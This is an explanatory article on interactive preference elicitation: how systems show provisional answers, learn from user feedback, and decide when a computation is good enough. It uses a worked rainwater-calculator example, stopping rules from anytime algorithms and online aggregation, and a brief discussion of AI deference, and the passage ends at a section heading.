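# Interactive Preference Elicitation: Provisional Answers, User Feedback and Learning What Is Good Enough

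## What a preference elicitation loop is

A preference elicitation loop is a cycle in which a system gives a user an answer, gets her reaction, revises its estimate of what she wants, and then improves the answer, asks her another question or stops. The loop helps a system make decisions for people who cannot state in advance everything they care about, as most people usually cannot. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) describes uses for preference elicitation ranging from product websites, where little is at stake, to clinical decisions.

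Take a calculator with a slow sum to do. A user wants to know how much rainwater her roof will collect in a wet month, and the calculator needs several minutes to work through the weather records. After a second the display shows 250 litres, correct to within 4%, and under it the words "good enough?" She is choosing between a 200-litre tank and a 300-litre one. Any true figure from 240 to 260 litres leads her to buy the bigger tank, so she presses yes and the calculator stops. If she already owned a 255-litre tank and wanted to know whether it would overflow, the same display would be no use to her. She would press no, and the calculator would carry on. (The calculator is an illustration, though some real ones do show more digits on request.)

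The exchange has five steps.

1. The calculator shows a provisional answer, meaning a usable result from a computation that is still running, along with a bound on its error.
2. The user replies, here with yes or no.
3. The system updates its preference model: its probabilities over what she values. For the calculator that comes down to how much an error costs her compared with waiting.
4. It decides whether to stop, keep computing or ask something else.
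5. Unless it has stopped, it shows the next answer or question, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose the calculator's designer assumes there are two equally common types of user, and measures how bad an outcome is for them in points of loss. A 4% error means no loss for rough planners but a loss of 10 points for precise users. Waiting for the exact figure means a loss of 3 points for either type. Before the user replies, the expected loss is 5 points (half of 10) for stopping and 3 for waiting, so the calculator should keep going.

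The designer also has to assume how likely each type of user is to press yes or no. Suppose a rough planner who sees a 4% error presses yes nine times in ten, and a precise user presses yes two times in ten, out of haste or because she misread the display. These assumed probabilities of each reply, given what the user really wants, are called the response model. Out of 100 users, half of each type, 45 rough planners and 10 precise users press yes. After a yes, the probability that the user needs precision is 10 in 55, or 18%, so the expected loss from stopping drops to 1.8 points and the calculator stops. After a no, the probability is 40 in 45, or 89%, so the expected loss from stopping rises to 8.9 points and the calculator continues.

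Published loops have a similar structure but differ in, among other things, when they stop. *Preference Construction* (2025) describes a loop that updates a probability distribution after each comparison the participant makes and ends after a number of rounds that the designer sets at the start. The loop in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) instead keeps the set of all utility functions that fit the replies so far and ends when that set is small enough. It assumes error-free replies, so one mistaken reply could permanently rule out the true function. *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) uses an older rule that seems closer to what "good enough" means. It stops when the expected loss from acting on the current recommendation falls below a threshold. With a fixed number of rounds,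 a loop can continue long after the choice is clear, and a set of utility functions can shrink a great deal through questions that don't affect the choice.

### Two things to find out

When the calculator starts, both the exact result and the precision this user needs are unknown. More computing will produce the exact result, but only the user can say how much precision she needs.

A faster chip produces the result sooner but doesn't determine how accurate it needs to be. A calculator that always runs to the end makes the tank buyer wait for digits that cannot change her purchase, and many computations never end. The square root of two, for example, has no last digit, and the arithmetic doesn't determine where to stop. Suppose the buyer says at the start that an error of 1% is acceptable. The calculator still has to work out how far off its current figure is and how long it will take to reach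 1%. If that would take an hour, she may settle for 2%, because her preference was about both error and waiting time.

Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, write the same split as a formula. They look for the design *x* that maximises *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *f*(*x*) is the list of outcomes that an experiment on *x* would produce and *g* is how much the decision-maker likes such a list. Learning *f* takes slow experiments, for instance trials of rival versions of a website. Learning *g* takes questions. The usual shortcuts all have a flaw, on their account:

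- The decision-maker could state her full trade-off at the outset, but people often cannot.
- The experimenter could map every efficient compromise between the outcomes and let her pick at the end. She usually cares about one corner of that map, and the experiments elsewhere go to waste.
- She could compare finished designs, in which case she has to wait for experiments to finish before she can say anything more.

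Their own method alternates between questions and experiments. In one short sitting, she compares pairs of outcomes, some of them hypothetical, and her answers guide the next batch of experiments. The calculator could likewise ask whether she would prefer 1% in two minutes to 4% now, before it does the extra work. In simulations this method clearly beat the shortcuts that Lin and colleagues tested against it, though simulations cannot show how much patience real decision-makers have for hypothetical questions.

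*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) separates the goals of an allocation policy, which people have to supply, from the means of achieving them, which a computer can search for. The researchers asked people to compare the outcomes of allocation rather than individual decisions about who gets a heart, and found that about 40 pairwise comparisons were enough to learn an accurate utility function. They then optimised a policy against that function. The policy reached 95% of the best utility attainable with hindsight, compared with 66% for current US policy. Both percentages are measured by the elicited utility function, so they show how well each policy serves the stated goals. Whether those goals are the right ones depends on the comparisons. The researchers finished eliciting preferences before optimising the policy, whereas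 the calculator's loop does both together because the system also has to learn about the user's patience.

### Preference learning, active learning and what the loop adds

In this literature, a preference is an ordering of outcomes. For example, the tank buyer would rather have an estimate of 250 litres now, accurate to within 4%, than an exact figure in five minutes. Many authors give each outcome a utility, which is the negative of its loss.

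A query is anything the system shows or asks to learn about a user's preferences. Boutilier notes that any interaction with a user can provide noisy information about her preferences, so the calculator's "good enough?" counts as a query. So does asking her to pick her favourite item from a slate, as in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019). The standard gamble, the classic query of decision theory, is more demanding. The user says whether she would take some outcome for certain or prefer a lottery that yields the best possible outcome with probability *l* and the worst otherwise. If she is indifferent at *l* = 0.7, the outcome has a utility of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Boutilier models responses to such questions with two error rates, one for a mistaken yes and one for a mistaken no.

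Preference learning means inferring what people value from their choices, ratings, rankings or corrections. *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding* (Hüllermeier and Słowiński, 2024) describes it broadly as machine learning with preference data. In one of its examples, a search engine user clicks on one link and ignores those next to it, and the learner treats this as a noisy sign that she prefers the page she opened. Each such preference for *a* over *b* becomes a constraint *f*(*a*) > *f*(*b*) on an unknown utility function *f*, and the learner looks for a function that satisfies as many constraints as possible.

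In active learning, a machine learning program chooses which examples to have labeled or which questions to have answered. The aim is high accuracy from few labels, because labels take time or money to obtain. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes a program that sorts newsgroup posts into baseball and hockey. The program reached 81% accuracy after 30 labels when it requested labels for the posts it was least certain about, and 73% when the 30 posts were picked at random.

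Preference learning therefore supplies the loop's update, and active learning supplies its choice of question. Neither includes the decision that the calculator has to make now, which takes up the user's time. The baseball program succeeds if it labels new posts correctly, whereas the calculator has to give this user a figure she can use without making her wait for nothing, and it may do so while being quite wrong about most of her preferences. Boutilier gives the example of an outcome that cannot happen in the situation at hand. The user's feelings about it do not matter to the decision, however little the system knows of them. Questions that improve the recommendation can therefore differ from questions that reveal a lot about the user's preferences.

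In Boutilier's formulation, the system picks one action at each step from a list that contains every query, with its cost, and every final decision. A query is worth asking only if the benefit of the reply, called its value of information, exceeds that cost. A final decision ends the process. A provisional answer is harder to classify, because it is both a result the user can accept and a query about whether she wants to. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) describes a similar approach as the usual one when knowledge of the user is incomplete, in which the system recommends a configuration based on partial information and then refines it.

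A person answering questions also differs from the "oracle" of the active learning literature, which labels whatever it receives. Settles recounts an experiment by Baum and Lang in which a learner generated images of handwritten characters for people to label. Many of the images were hybrids that nobody could recognise as any character. The calculator's designer faces a milder form of this problem. A question about the user's marginal rate of substitution between error and delay might be ideal for the update, but almost no one could answer it.

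People can also have good reason to accept less than the ideal. Park, Donahue and Raghavan, in *When to Ask a Question*, point out that someone who could write a perfect email herself will accept a slightly worse one if a language model produces it with little supervision. In their simplest model, the user has *n* yes-or-no preferences about the output. The system asks about *k* of them, guesses the rest and gets *B* wrong, so her utility is *n* − *k* − *B*. Each question lowers her utility as much as a wrong guess does. With ten preferences, her utility is 5 whether the system asks three questions and guesses two wrong or asks none and guesses five wrong. The equal weighting is a simplification, and they vary it in their empirical work, but it shows why a system that asks about everything serves her badly.

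### One user now, or many people beforehand

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known use of human preferences in AI, works differently from a preference elicitation loop. It collects people's judgements of a system's outputs, often which of two is better, and fits a reward model to predict those judgements. Training then adjusts the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

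RLHF can also be interactive during training, so it differs from a preference elicitation loop mostly in who replies and what has to wait for the reply. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) cover only methods in which the agent does not have to pause for feedback and the human need not always be present, which they consider key to making RLHF practical. The calculator's user is always present and has to wait while it computes. Hüllermeier and Słowiński make a related distinction between preference learning, which mostly aims to predict well across a population, and decision aiding, which aims to satisfy one decision-maker or a small group whose fatigue limits how much data can be collected.

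With the calculator's invented numbers, the best single rule for the whole population is to run every computation to the end, at a loss of 3 points each. Asking one yes-or-no question lowers the average loss to about 2.35, not counting the effort of pressing the button. The rough planners benefit because they no longer have to wait for the full computation that other users need. Park and colleagues describe a similar effect in language models, where guesses based on what most people like can disadvantage users with unusual tastes.

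Choosing the training questions well does not close this gap. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, use active learning to decide which preference labels to collect for aligning large language models, and they report needing fewer labels than existing methods. But the labels are still collected before the model is used, and the person who eventually uses it may never have been asked anything. A trained model could ask her itself. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, gave 21 language models tasks in which a correct answer also had to suit a particular user, such as a medical explanation with the right amount of jargon. The models could ask up to five questions and asked 1.42 on average. The users were simulated and the models are at least a year old, so the figure is weak evidence about current systems, but it suggests that general ability does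 not by itself lead a model to ask questions.

The two approaches can be combined. Chajewska and colleagues suggested learning the starting probabilities from a population of similar people and then questioning the individual. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026) similarly builds its starting preference model from domain knowledge and data about the options, then uses a language model to question the user in conversation. In simulated tests on investment portfolios, it reduced regret within the first few exchanges, where regret is the extra loss compared with a system that already knew the user's preferences.

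More fundamentally, researchers disagree about whether the user has a settled preference to find. Boutilier's model assumes a utility function that stays fixed during the exchange. In the decision-aiding tradition that Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe, decision-makers construct their preferences with the help of the method rather than starting with them ready-made. Boutilier's assumption is probably close enough for choosing a percentage on a calculator, but it seems less reliable for a choice the user has never faced.

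### Why overseers of AI systems care

If the calculator's starting probability that the user is a rough planner were 1 instead of one half, the same update by Bayes' rule would return 1 whichever button she pressed. Her reply couldn't change the decision, so asking would waste her time. At one half, her reply did change the decision, and a system built to keep her losses low did better by asking.

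The hope is that this also works when much more is at stake than a water tank. An AI system that is unsure of its goal has a reason to ask people about it, and perhaps to defer to them, that a system with a fixed goal lacks. *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, discusses the argument that a well-motivated AI would not need to work out human values for itself, because it could present the options and ask. For this to work, the AI would have to ask when the issue is important to humans, and in a way that brings out their genuine preferences. The post's concern is that both are much easier for an AI that already knows those preferences.

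## Giving a fast answer and deciding when to stop computing

After one second, the rainwater calculator shows 250 litres, correct to within 4%, with most of the weather records still unread. How a system estimates its error depends on the kind of computation. Exact-real arithmetic gives an error bound that always holds. A database that samples its records gives an interval that holds with a stated probability, usually 95%. For most other algorithms nobody can prove a useful bound, so a designer runs them on many old problems and records how good their answers tend to be after a given number of seconds. With any of these estimates, the system must still weigh the remaining error against the user's time.

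### Digits on demand

The calculator app on many Android phones uses exact-real arithmetic, which Boehm (2020) describes in *Towards an API for the Real Numbers*. Most software instead stores a number to about 16 significant digits and rounds after every operation. This is fast and usually harmless, but it can give a badly wrong result even for a short expression. For example, cos(10⁻⁸) − 1 comes out as 0, when the true value is about −5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

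The program represents a number *x* as a function that takes an error tolerance *e* and returns a fraction that differs from *x* by less than *e*. To find *x* + *y* to within one unit in the last binary place, the program computes *x* and *y* to two further places, adds them and rounds. Each input is off by less than a quarter of a unit and rounding adds at most half, so the total error is less than one unit. Other operations have similar rules, but some need far more precision in the intermediate steps. For example, finding the first digit of tan(arctan(10¹⁰⁰)) requires computing the arctangent to about 100 digits. The user sets only the final tolerance, and the program works out how precise each intermediate step has to be.

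A calculator user can set the precision of an answer by scrolling. The decimal digits of one third never end, so the calculator shows as many as fit and computes more when she scrolls sideways. It also works ahead in the background, adding about a fifth to the digits it already has, which hides the delay for the first few thousand. It cuts digits off instead of rounding them, so a 7 at the edge of the screen doesn't turn into a 6 as she scrolls past. A provisional answer is easier to act on if the digits already shown don't change as more are added. The system can also learn something about what she wants from how far she scrolls, though a user who reaches the 30,000th digit of π is probably curious rather than in need of that precision.

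A program using exact-real arithmetic cannot always find out whether two numbers are equal. It can compute both to more and more digits, which eventually reveals any difference. If they are equal, the comparison never ends, since agreement to a million places doesn't rule out a difference in the next one. No program can avoid this problem for every computable number. For any program *P*, we can define a number whose *n*th decimal digit is 1 if *P* halts at exactly step *n*, and 0 otherwise. Running *P* for *n* steps gives the number's first *n* decimal digits. The number equals zero only if *P* never halts, so a general test for zero would determine which programs halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

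On a calculator the problem arises in division, because the program has to find a nonzero digit in the divisor before it can divide. An early version of the Android calculator rejected 1 ÷ 0 at once, but on 1 ÷ (π² ÷ π − π), whose divisor is also zero, it searched until it ran out of time. Boehm uses results from number theory to settle the easy cases exactly and accepts that hard ones remain. The later calculator recognises (√17)² as 17, whereas the earlier one displayed 17.000000, with more zeros for as far as the user scrolled.

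A preference elicitation loop can have the same problem. Suppose the owner of the 255-litre tank wants to know whether it will overflow, and the calculator continues until the answer is clear. If the true figure is exactly 255, the calculator may never stop. A better rule is to stop when the remaining gap is too small to matter to her, or when a time limit runs out.

### Running estimates from a sample

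Many sums are slow because they cover a lot of records. In *Online Aggregation*, Hellerstein, Haas and Wang (1997) address the frustration of database users who wait a long time for a single final answer. They propose showing an estimate with a confidence interval early on, updating both as the query runs and letting the user control it during the run. They built a first version into the database system POSTGRES. Lecture slides about the system by Fashing and President, also titled *Online Aggregation*, show a sample screen for the average grade on a course. With 14% of the work done, the estimate is 2.6336, accurate to within about 0.065 at 95% confidence. Someone who only needs to know whether the average is above 2.5 might well stop there.

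The system has to read the records in random order. If it read them in the order the database stores them, the first 14% could all come from one lenient year. With random order, the error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records read, so halving the error takes four times as many records.

Queries that combine several tables, called joins, are harder to sample. *Ripple Joins for Online Aggregation* (Haas and Hellerstein, 1999) introduced join algorithms designed to minimise the time until the estimate is acceptably precise, whereas traditional ones minimise the time to completion. With later sampling methods, one join on a standard benchmark yields an estimate with a 2.4% interval within a second, while running it in full takes over two minutes.

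*Online Aggregation 10-Year Feedback*, a talk by Hellerstein, Haas and Wang (2007), lists approximate confidence intervals, based on the central limit theorem, and conservative ones, based on Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose grades run from 0 to 4 with a standard deviation of 1. After *n* records, the approximate 95% interval extends 1.96/√*n* either side of the estimated average, which is 0.065 for 900 records. The conservative interval extends 4√(ln 40/(2*n*)), which is 0.18 for 900 records, and needs about 7,000 records to narrow to 0.065.

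The conservative interval is wider, but its guarantee is stronger because it requires only the range of the values and holds at any sample size. The approximate interval can be badly wrong when a few rare records make up much of the total. For example, a sample of rainfall data might miss the one storm that would have filled the tank.

### Looking at an interval more than once

Both formulas give 95% confidence only when the sample size is fixed in advance, but online aggregation encourages users to watch the interval and stop when they are satisfied with it.

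Suppose the true average grade is exactly 2.5, and a user checks the approximate 95% interval after every 100 records, up to 2,000. She plans to stop as soon as the interval lies wholly above or wholly below 2.5. At any single look, the interval has a 5% chance of missing 2.5. The chance of at least one miss is about 14% over five looks and about 25% over all 20. So roughly one such user in four stops with a false conclusion, even though the display reads "95%". If she could keep looking forever, she would be certain to reach a false conclusion eventually.

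How much harm this does depends on the stopping rule. A calculator that stops once the interval is narrow enough, say 2% either way, runs much less risk, because the width depends mainly on how many records it has read and how spread out they are. The dangerous rules stop when the estimate falls on a particular side of a threshold, but these are often the useful ones, because the owner of the 255-litre tank cares about such a threshold.

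The repair is a sequence of intervals that has at least a 95% chance of containing the truth at every look, however many there are. A simple way to build one is to divide the permitted 5% among the looks. Look number *i* gets 5% divided by *i*(*i* + 1), which is 2.5% for the first look, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. These shares add up to 5% even over infinitely many looks. The chance that any interval misses is at most the sum of the separate chances, so the user can stop whenever she likes, for whatever reason, and the guarantee still holds. (If the separate intervals are approximate ones, so is the guarantee.)

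Shrinking the allowance at each look widens the intervals. At the tenth look the allowance is down to 0.045%, and the multiplier in the approximate formula rises from 1.96 to about 3.5, which makes the interval 1.8 times as wide. The system can limit this widening by spacing out its looks. If it updates the interval only when the number of records has doubled, ten looks take it from 100 records to 51,200. More refined constructions widen the interval less and allow a look after every record. For a loop that repeatedly checks whether an estimate is good enough, the extra width seems well worth accepting, at least where the user's answer depends on which side of a threshold the estimate falls.

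Exact-real bounds avoid the problem altogether. Each of them is certain, so looking a thousand times adds no risk.

### What people do with partial results

An accurate interval helps only if people will use an unfinished answer. Fisher, Popov and colleagues (2012), in *Trust Me, I'm Partially Right*, worked with analysts whose queries over very large databases often ran overnight. With waits that long, analysts don't try ideas that will probably lead nowhere. The researchers gave three teams a tool called sampleAction, which showed results from a growing sample of the data, to see whether analysts would trust these results enough to make decisions on the spot and ask more adventurous questions. The teams' experience suggested that the tool could make analysis faster and more exploratory. However, the study covered only three teams, and analysts' willingness to act on a partial result doesn't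 show that they are right to do so.

Zgraggen, Galakatos and colleagues (2016) ran a more controlled comparison in *How Progressive Visualizations Affect Exploratory Analysis*. They logged what people did while exploring data sets and had them think aloud. In one condition, results appeared only after the program had processed all the data. In another, approximate results appeared quickly and then improved. A third, hypothetical condition showed finished results almost at once. They found that people made discoveries as quickly and covered as much of the data with improving results as with instant ones, but did worse on both measures when they had to wait. This is the best evidence here for showing provisional answers, though a count of discoveries doesn't show how many would hold up on the complete data, since people can see patterns in a half-finished chart that later disappear.

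Outside the laboratory, the record is mixed. Hellerstein and colleagues list customers' aversion to statistics and the cost of rewriting a database engine among the reasons online aggregation had not caught on commercially. The first reviewers of the Android calculator didn't notice its new arithmetic, but users liked being able to scroll for more digits. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that people who have no patience for confidence intervals will still happily ask for more digits when they want them. That is one reason to display the question "good enough?" rather than one about confidence levels.

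### Anytime algorithms and the value of computing longer

An anytime algorithm has a valid answer ready whenever someone stops it, and the answer tends to improve the longer it runs. Examples include sampling a database and a route planner that finds one route immediately, then looks for shorter ones. In *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, Zilberstein (1996) names signal interpretation, real-time diagnosis and repair, and mobile robot control as areas where computing the optimal answer is infeasible or uneconomical.

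A performance profile describes how fast an anytime algorithm improves its answer. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, write it as Pr(*q* | *t*), the probability that the answer has quality *q* after running for time *t*. In practice, the profile is a table that the designer fills in by running the algorithm on many problems. It records what usually happens on those problems, so it doesn't guarantee the quality of the answer to a new one, and it is less reliable when the new problem is unlike them.

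When to stop also depends on what the improvement is worth. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, splits the value of a computation into two parts: the expected utility of the best action given the results so far, and the utility lost by computing. The loss comes mostly from delay but can include, for instance, a physician's difficulty in understanding how a machine reached its recommendation. Computing longer is worth the gain in the first part minus the extra loss in the second. Horvitz contrasts this with the usual theory of algorithms, in which an unfinished computation is worth nothing, even though a half-sorted file, for example, is often of some use.

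The rainwater calculator shows how this works for a user whose preferences are fully known. Take a slower machine than before, whose error after *t* seconds is 10/√*t* percentage points. Each percentage point of error costs the user *k* points of loss and each second of waiting costs her 0.04 points, so stopping at time *t* costs her

loss(*t*) = 10*k*/√*t* + 0.04*t*.

The first term falls at a rate of 5*k*/*t*^(3/2) per second, while the second rises at 0.04 per second. The loss is lowest when these rates are equal, at *t* = 25·*k*^(2/3) seconds. The error then adds 2·*k*^(2/3) to her loss and the wait adds *k*^(2/3), for a total of 3·*k*^(2/3).

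| Cost of a percentage point of error (*k*) | Best stopping time | Error at that time | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 6.25 seconds | 4% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 25 seconds | 2% | 3 |
| 8 | 100 seconds | 1% | 12 |

A system can find the same stopping times without calculus by checking whether one more second would reduce the loss from error by more than it adds to the loss from waiting. For the user with *k* = 1, the 25th second reduces the loss from error by 0.041 points and adds 0.04 to the loss from waiting, so it is just worth using. The 26th would reduce the loss from error by only 0.039, so the system stops after 25 seconds.

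All three users typed the same sum into the same machine, yet the calculator should run 16 times as long for the last user as for the first. If it stops at 25 seconds for everyone, the user with *k* = 8 loses 17 points instead of 12, and the user with *k* = 1/8 loses 1.25 instead of 0.75. The calculator can't infer *k* from the sum, so it has to learn it from each user's replies.

The calculator doesn't need a very precise estimate of *k*, because the loss curve is fairly flat around its lowest point. Stopping at half the best time adds only 11% to the loss, and stopping at double adds 14%. Assuming a *k* that is eight times too high makes the calculator run four times too long, which adds 67%, while assuming one eight times too low adds 42%. A rough estimate of the user's *k* therefore gives most of the benefit, and there may be little point in pressing her for a more precise one.

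The formula also simplifies by treating every percentage point of error as equally harmful, but the tank buyer loses nothing from an error that cannot change her purchase. Her loss jumps at the threshold where her choice changes, so the best time to stop is when the whole interval lies on one side of that threshold.

### Stopping when progress is uncertain

The slow calculator's error follows a known curve, so the system can pick the stopping time before it starts. Hansen and Zilberstein call this a fixed allocation. If the profile is uncertain, the system can still choose the time with the highest expected utility, averaged over the possible qualities of the answer. This works well if the algorithm's progress varies little from one problem to the next. If progress varies a lot, as is common in AI problem-solving, the system should monitor the computation and decide when to stop as it runs.

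To do that, it needs a different kind of profile, one that gives the probability of reaching quality *q*′ after a further stretch of time when the present quality is *q*. It also needs a measure of the present quality, which can be difficult to get. Hansen and Zilberstein give the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. A tour of 260 miles is nearly perfect if the shortest possible tour is 250 miles but poor if the shortest is 100, and the program hasn't yet found that shortest length. The usual solution is to treat a bound on the error as the measure of quality, which is one reason a good bound is useful even when the user never sees it.

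The simplest monitoring rule is to look one step ahead. At each check, the system estimates the expected utility of stopping after one more step and continues if that exceeds the utility of stopping now. Hansen and Zilberstein prove that this rule is optimal if checking takes negligible time and a step that isn't worth taking is never followed by one that is. The second condition holds when improvements bring diminishing returns and each further second of delay reduces utility by at least as much as the last. Both are true of the slow calculator.

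Many algorithms improve unevenly, so a system that looks only one step ahead can stop too early. Suppose the error is 4 percentage points and the user has *k* = 1. The next ten seconds will bring no improvement, but the ten after that have an even chance of cutting the error to 2 points. If the system looks one step ahead, it calculates a time penalty of 0.4 points with no gain and stops. Looking two steps ahead, it calculates an expected gain of 1 point against a penalty of 0.8, so it correctly continues.

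Hansen and Zilberstein deal with such cases by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the longest permitted running time. At the last moment the system can only stop, so the value of each quality level is its utility. One step earlier, the designer's program compares the value of stopping with the average value of the levels that the algorithm might reach next, and keeps the better option. It repeats this back to the start. This produces a table of "stop" or "continue" decisions for every combination of time and quality, which the system looks up while it runs. The method assumes that future progress depends only on the present quality and not on how the algorithm got there.

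Checking can also add to the user's loss, because working out a fresh error bound takes time that could have gone into the answer. If each check adds 0.1 points, a calculator that checks every second for 25 seconds raises the loss from 3 points to 5.5. Hansen and Zilberstein's policy therefore sets both how long to run and whether to check or stop at the end of that run.

For example, suppose that after ten seconds half of all calculations have an error of 1 point and the other half, the slow ones, have an error of 5. Another 20 seconds would reduce the error of the slow ones to 2 and leave the rest unchanged. For a user with *k* = 1 who loses 0.04 points per second of waiting, the average loss is 3.4 points if the system always stops at ten seconds and 2.7 if it always runs for 30. If it checks once at ten seconds and continues only with the slow calculations, the average loss is 2.3 points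 plus whatever the check adds. The check is therefore worth making if it adds less than 0.4 points, the equivalent of ten seconds' wait.

The Protos system applied the one-step rule to emergency medicine. In *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, Horvitz and Rutledge (1991) describe a patient with very low blood pressure and a racing heart, caused by either heart failure or a lack of fluid. The main treatment for heart failure removes fluid from the body, while the treatment for a lack of fluid adds it, so giving the wrong one can kill the patient. Protos computes upper and lower bounds on the probability of heart failure, which tighten as it runs, and compares them with the probability at which the better treatment changes.

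In the default case, Protos stopped after 115 seconds and recommended treatment for heart failure. By then the lower bound had crossed the threshold, so further computing could not change the recommendation. The same was true for the tank buyer who pressed yes at 250 litres. Horvitz and Rutledge then lowered the patient's blood pressure in the model, which made delay more harmful. Protos now stopped after 30 seconds with the same recommendation, before either bound had reached the threshold. The best treatment was still uncertain, but the expected harm from waiting outweighed the expected benefit of more computing.

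To measure the harm of delay, they used a gamble much like Boutilier's standard gamble. The decision-maker imagines a remedy that either cures the acute illness at once or causes immediate, painless death, and names the risk of death at which he would be indifferent between that remedy and ordinary treatment at a given time. The more the delay harms him, the greater the risk he will accept. Rutledge himself was the emergency physician who supplied these judgements. The cases were simplified, and other algorithms could have solved them completely in less time than the one Protos was controlling. The tests therefore show that the stopping rule gives sensible results on a few examples, but not that it would help in a hospital.

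Protos also didn't always behave sensibly. In some cases the estimated value of computing fell to zero and later became positive again. In others it stayed positive for several steps while the patient's prospects kept getting worse. Increasing the penalty for delay sometimes made Protos compute for longer. Horvitz and Rutledge attribute some of this to Protos looking only one step ahead, so they added versions that look two or more steps ahead.

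A stopping policy of this kind also needs a profile, which takes many test runs to collect. In *Best-first Utility-guided Search*, Ruml and Do object to the work this takes in shortest-path problems. Their algorithm, BUGSY, uses the user's trade-off between search time and path cost to guide the search itself. This removes the need to train a separate stopping policy, but it makes the system more dependent on the right utility function, because a wrong one now affects which answers it looks for as well as when it stops.

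### How far this carries over to language models

A reasoning model, a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, is rather like an anytime algorithm. A developer can interrupt the steps, ask for an answer and decide whether to let the model continue, and some products give the user that control. The value of computation still applies, since longer reasoning has to improve the answer enough to justify the wait, but that improvement is hard to measure.

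If a language model is asked about the rainwater and replies "250 litres, give or take 4%", it has generated the 4% in the same way as the 250. No theorem relates that margin to the actual error, as one does for a random sample. More reasoning doesn't reliably improve the answer either, because a model can reach the right figure and then replace it with a wrong one. A developer can still measure a performance profile by interrupting the model at various points on questions with known answers. But the profile gives the average accuracy after a given number of steps, and the stopping rules above depend on how good the current answer is.

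A common substitute is a confidence score. It might come from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words, or from asking the question several times and counting how often the answers agree. The score is calibrated if about 90% of the answers that score 90% are right. Agreement alone doesn't ensure this, since five attempts can all make the same mistake. Five attempts also take five times as much computing as one, so the added computing matters when deciding whether to check.

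A developer can turn a score into something closer to a bound by testing it. Suppose a model stops reasoning once its score reaches 90%, and 6 of its answers are wrong on 300 new test questions where it stopped under this rule. The observed error rate is 2%, and the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 4%. This guarantee holds only if users' questions resemble the test questions, and it applies only to the average across them. An overall rate of 4% could include 1% on arithmetic and 20% on plumbing, and the person asking about her tank would not know which rate applies to her question.

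The developer must also choose the threshold beforehand. Trying 20 thresholds on the same 300 questions and keeping the one that looks best repeats the error of the user who watches an interval until it clears 2.5. The remedy is similar too. The developer can either divide the permitted chance of error among the thresholds or test the chosen one on new questions.

The model can sometimes hand the computation to a tool that does produce a valid bound. For the rainwater sum, it could write a database query and report the running estimate with its interval. The interval would cover the query's sampling error, but not the chance that the model had asked for the wrong month or used the house's floor area instead of its roof area.

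## Learning from the user's reply

A user who presses "no" under the answer "250 litres, correct to within 4%" may want a smaller error, may have noticed that the calculator used the wrong month, or may want the answer in gallons. More computing helps only if she wants a smaller error. Other kinds of reply can make her reason clearer, but most take more effort.

| Reply | What it reveals | What it costs the user | What it leaves open |
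|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | Whether this answer will do | One press | Why she rejected it, and how close it came |
| Choice between two answers | Which one suits her better | Reading and comparing both | Whether either is any good |
| Rating | Roughly how much she likes it | A judgement, slower on a fine scale | What to change, and what her "3" means |
| Edit | A version she likes better | Sometimes minutes of work | Why she made each change, and whether she fixed everything |
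| Critique ("cheaper than this") | Which way to move | Noticing a fault and naming it | How far to move, and what her words mean |
| Silence or leaving | Often very little | Nothing | Whether she was satisfied or gave up |

A rating seems to carry more information than a yes or no, but the extra detail has drawbacks. *Interacting with Recommenders* (Jugovac and Jannach, 2017) surveys research on systems that suggest items such as films and products. Users preferred finer scales, but they took longer to use them and rated fewer items. Many users never rate anything. Middling items took longer to rate than good ones, which is a problem for interactive elicitation because its hardest decisions concern answers that are nearly good enough. A scale from −5 to 5 also draws different ratings from one from 0 to 10, although both have eleven steps.

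Critiques are harder to interpret because they use ordinary words. "Cheaper" refers to a price, but there is no agreed measure of "funnier". *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (Biyik, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a film recommender that asks whether the user would like something funnier than the films shown. It estimates funniness from the tags that people attach to films. Its response model assumes that the user compares the films shown with an ideal film in her head, with some random error. If her ideal is funnier by one standard deviation of that error, the model predicts that she will answer "funnier" 84% of the time, and at two standard deviations 98%. Where the tags are sparse or inconsistent, the recommender averages these probabilities over the possible meanings of "funny" instead of assuming one.

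Giving no explicit feedback takes users no effort and is by far their most common response. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, note that asking for feedback can disrupt a conversation, so they looked for it in what users wrote next. Training on the content of those messages improved a model's answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) has a language model classify the user's next message as positive or negative. It instructs the model to count simply moving on as a good sign, but to lean towards negative if the message sounds neutral. Each rule seems reasonable, but both could apply to a user who types "next".

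One-click reactions are only slightly more informative. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), from Meta, calls them sparse and occasionally adversarial. Training a model to attract "Love" reactions raised their number by 28% in live tests, so they are predictable enough to train on, though a user may love an answer that is wrong. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded 59 paid workers' mouse movements and used their webcams to track where they looked. This data raised the accuracy of predicted preferences from 55% to 64%. The workers had no extra buttons to press, but most people would probably mind having a camera track their eyes.

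### Updating on a yes or no

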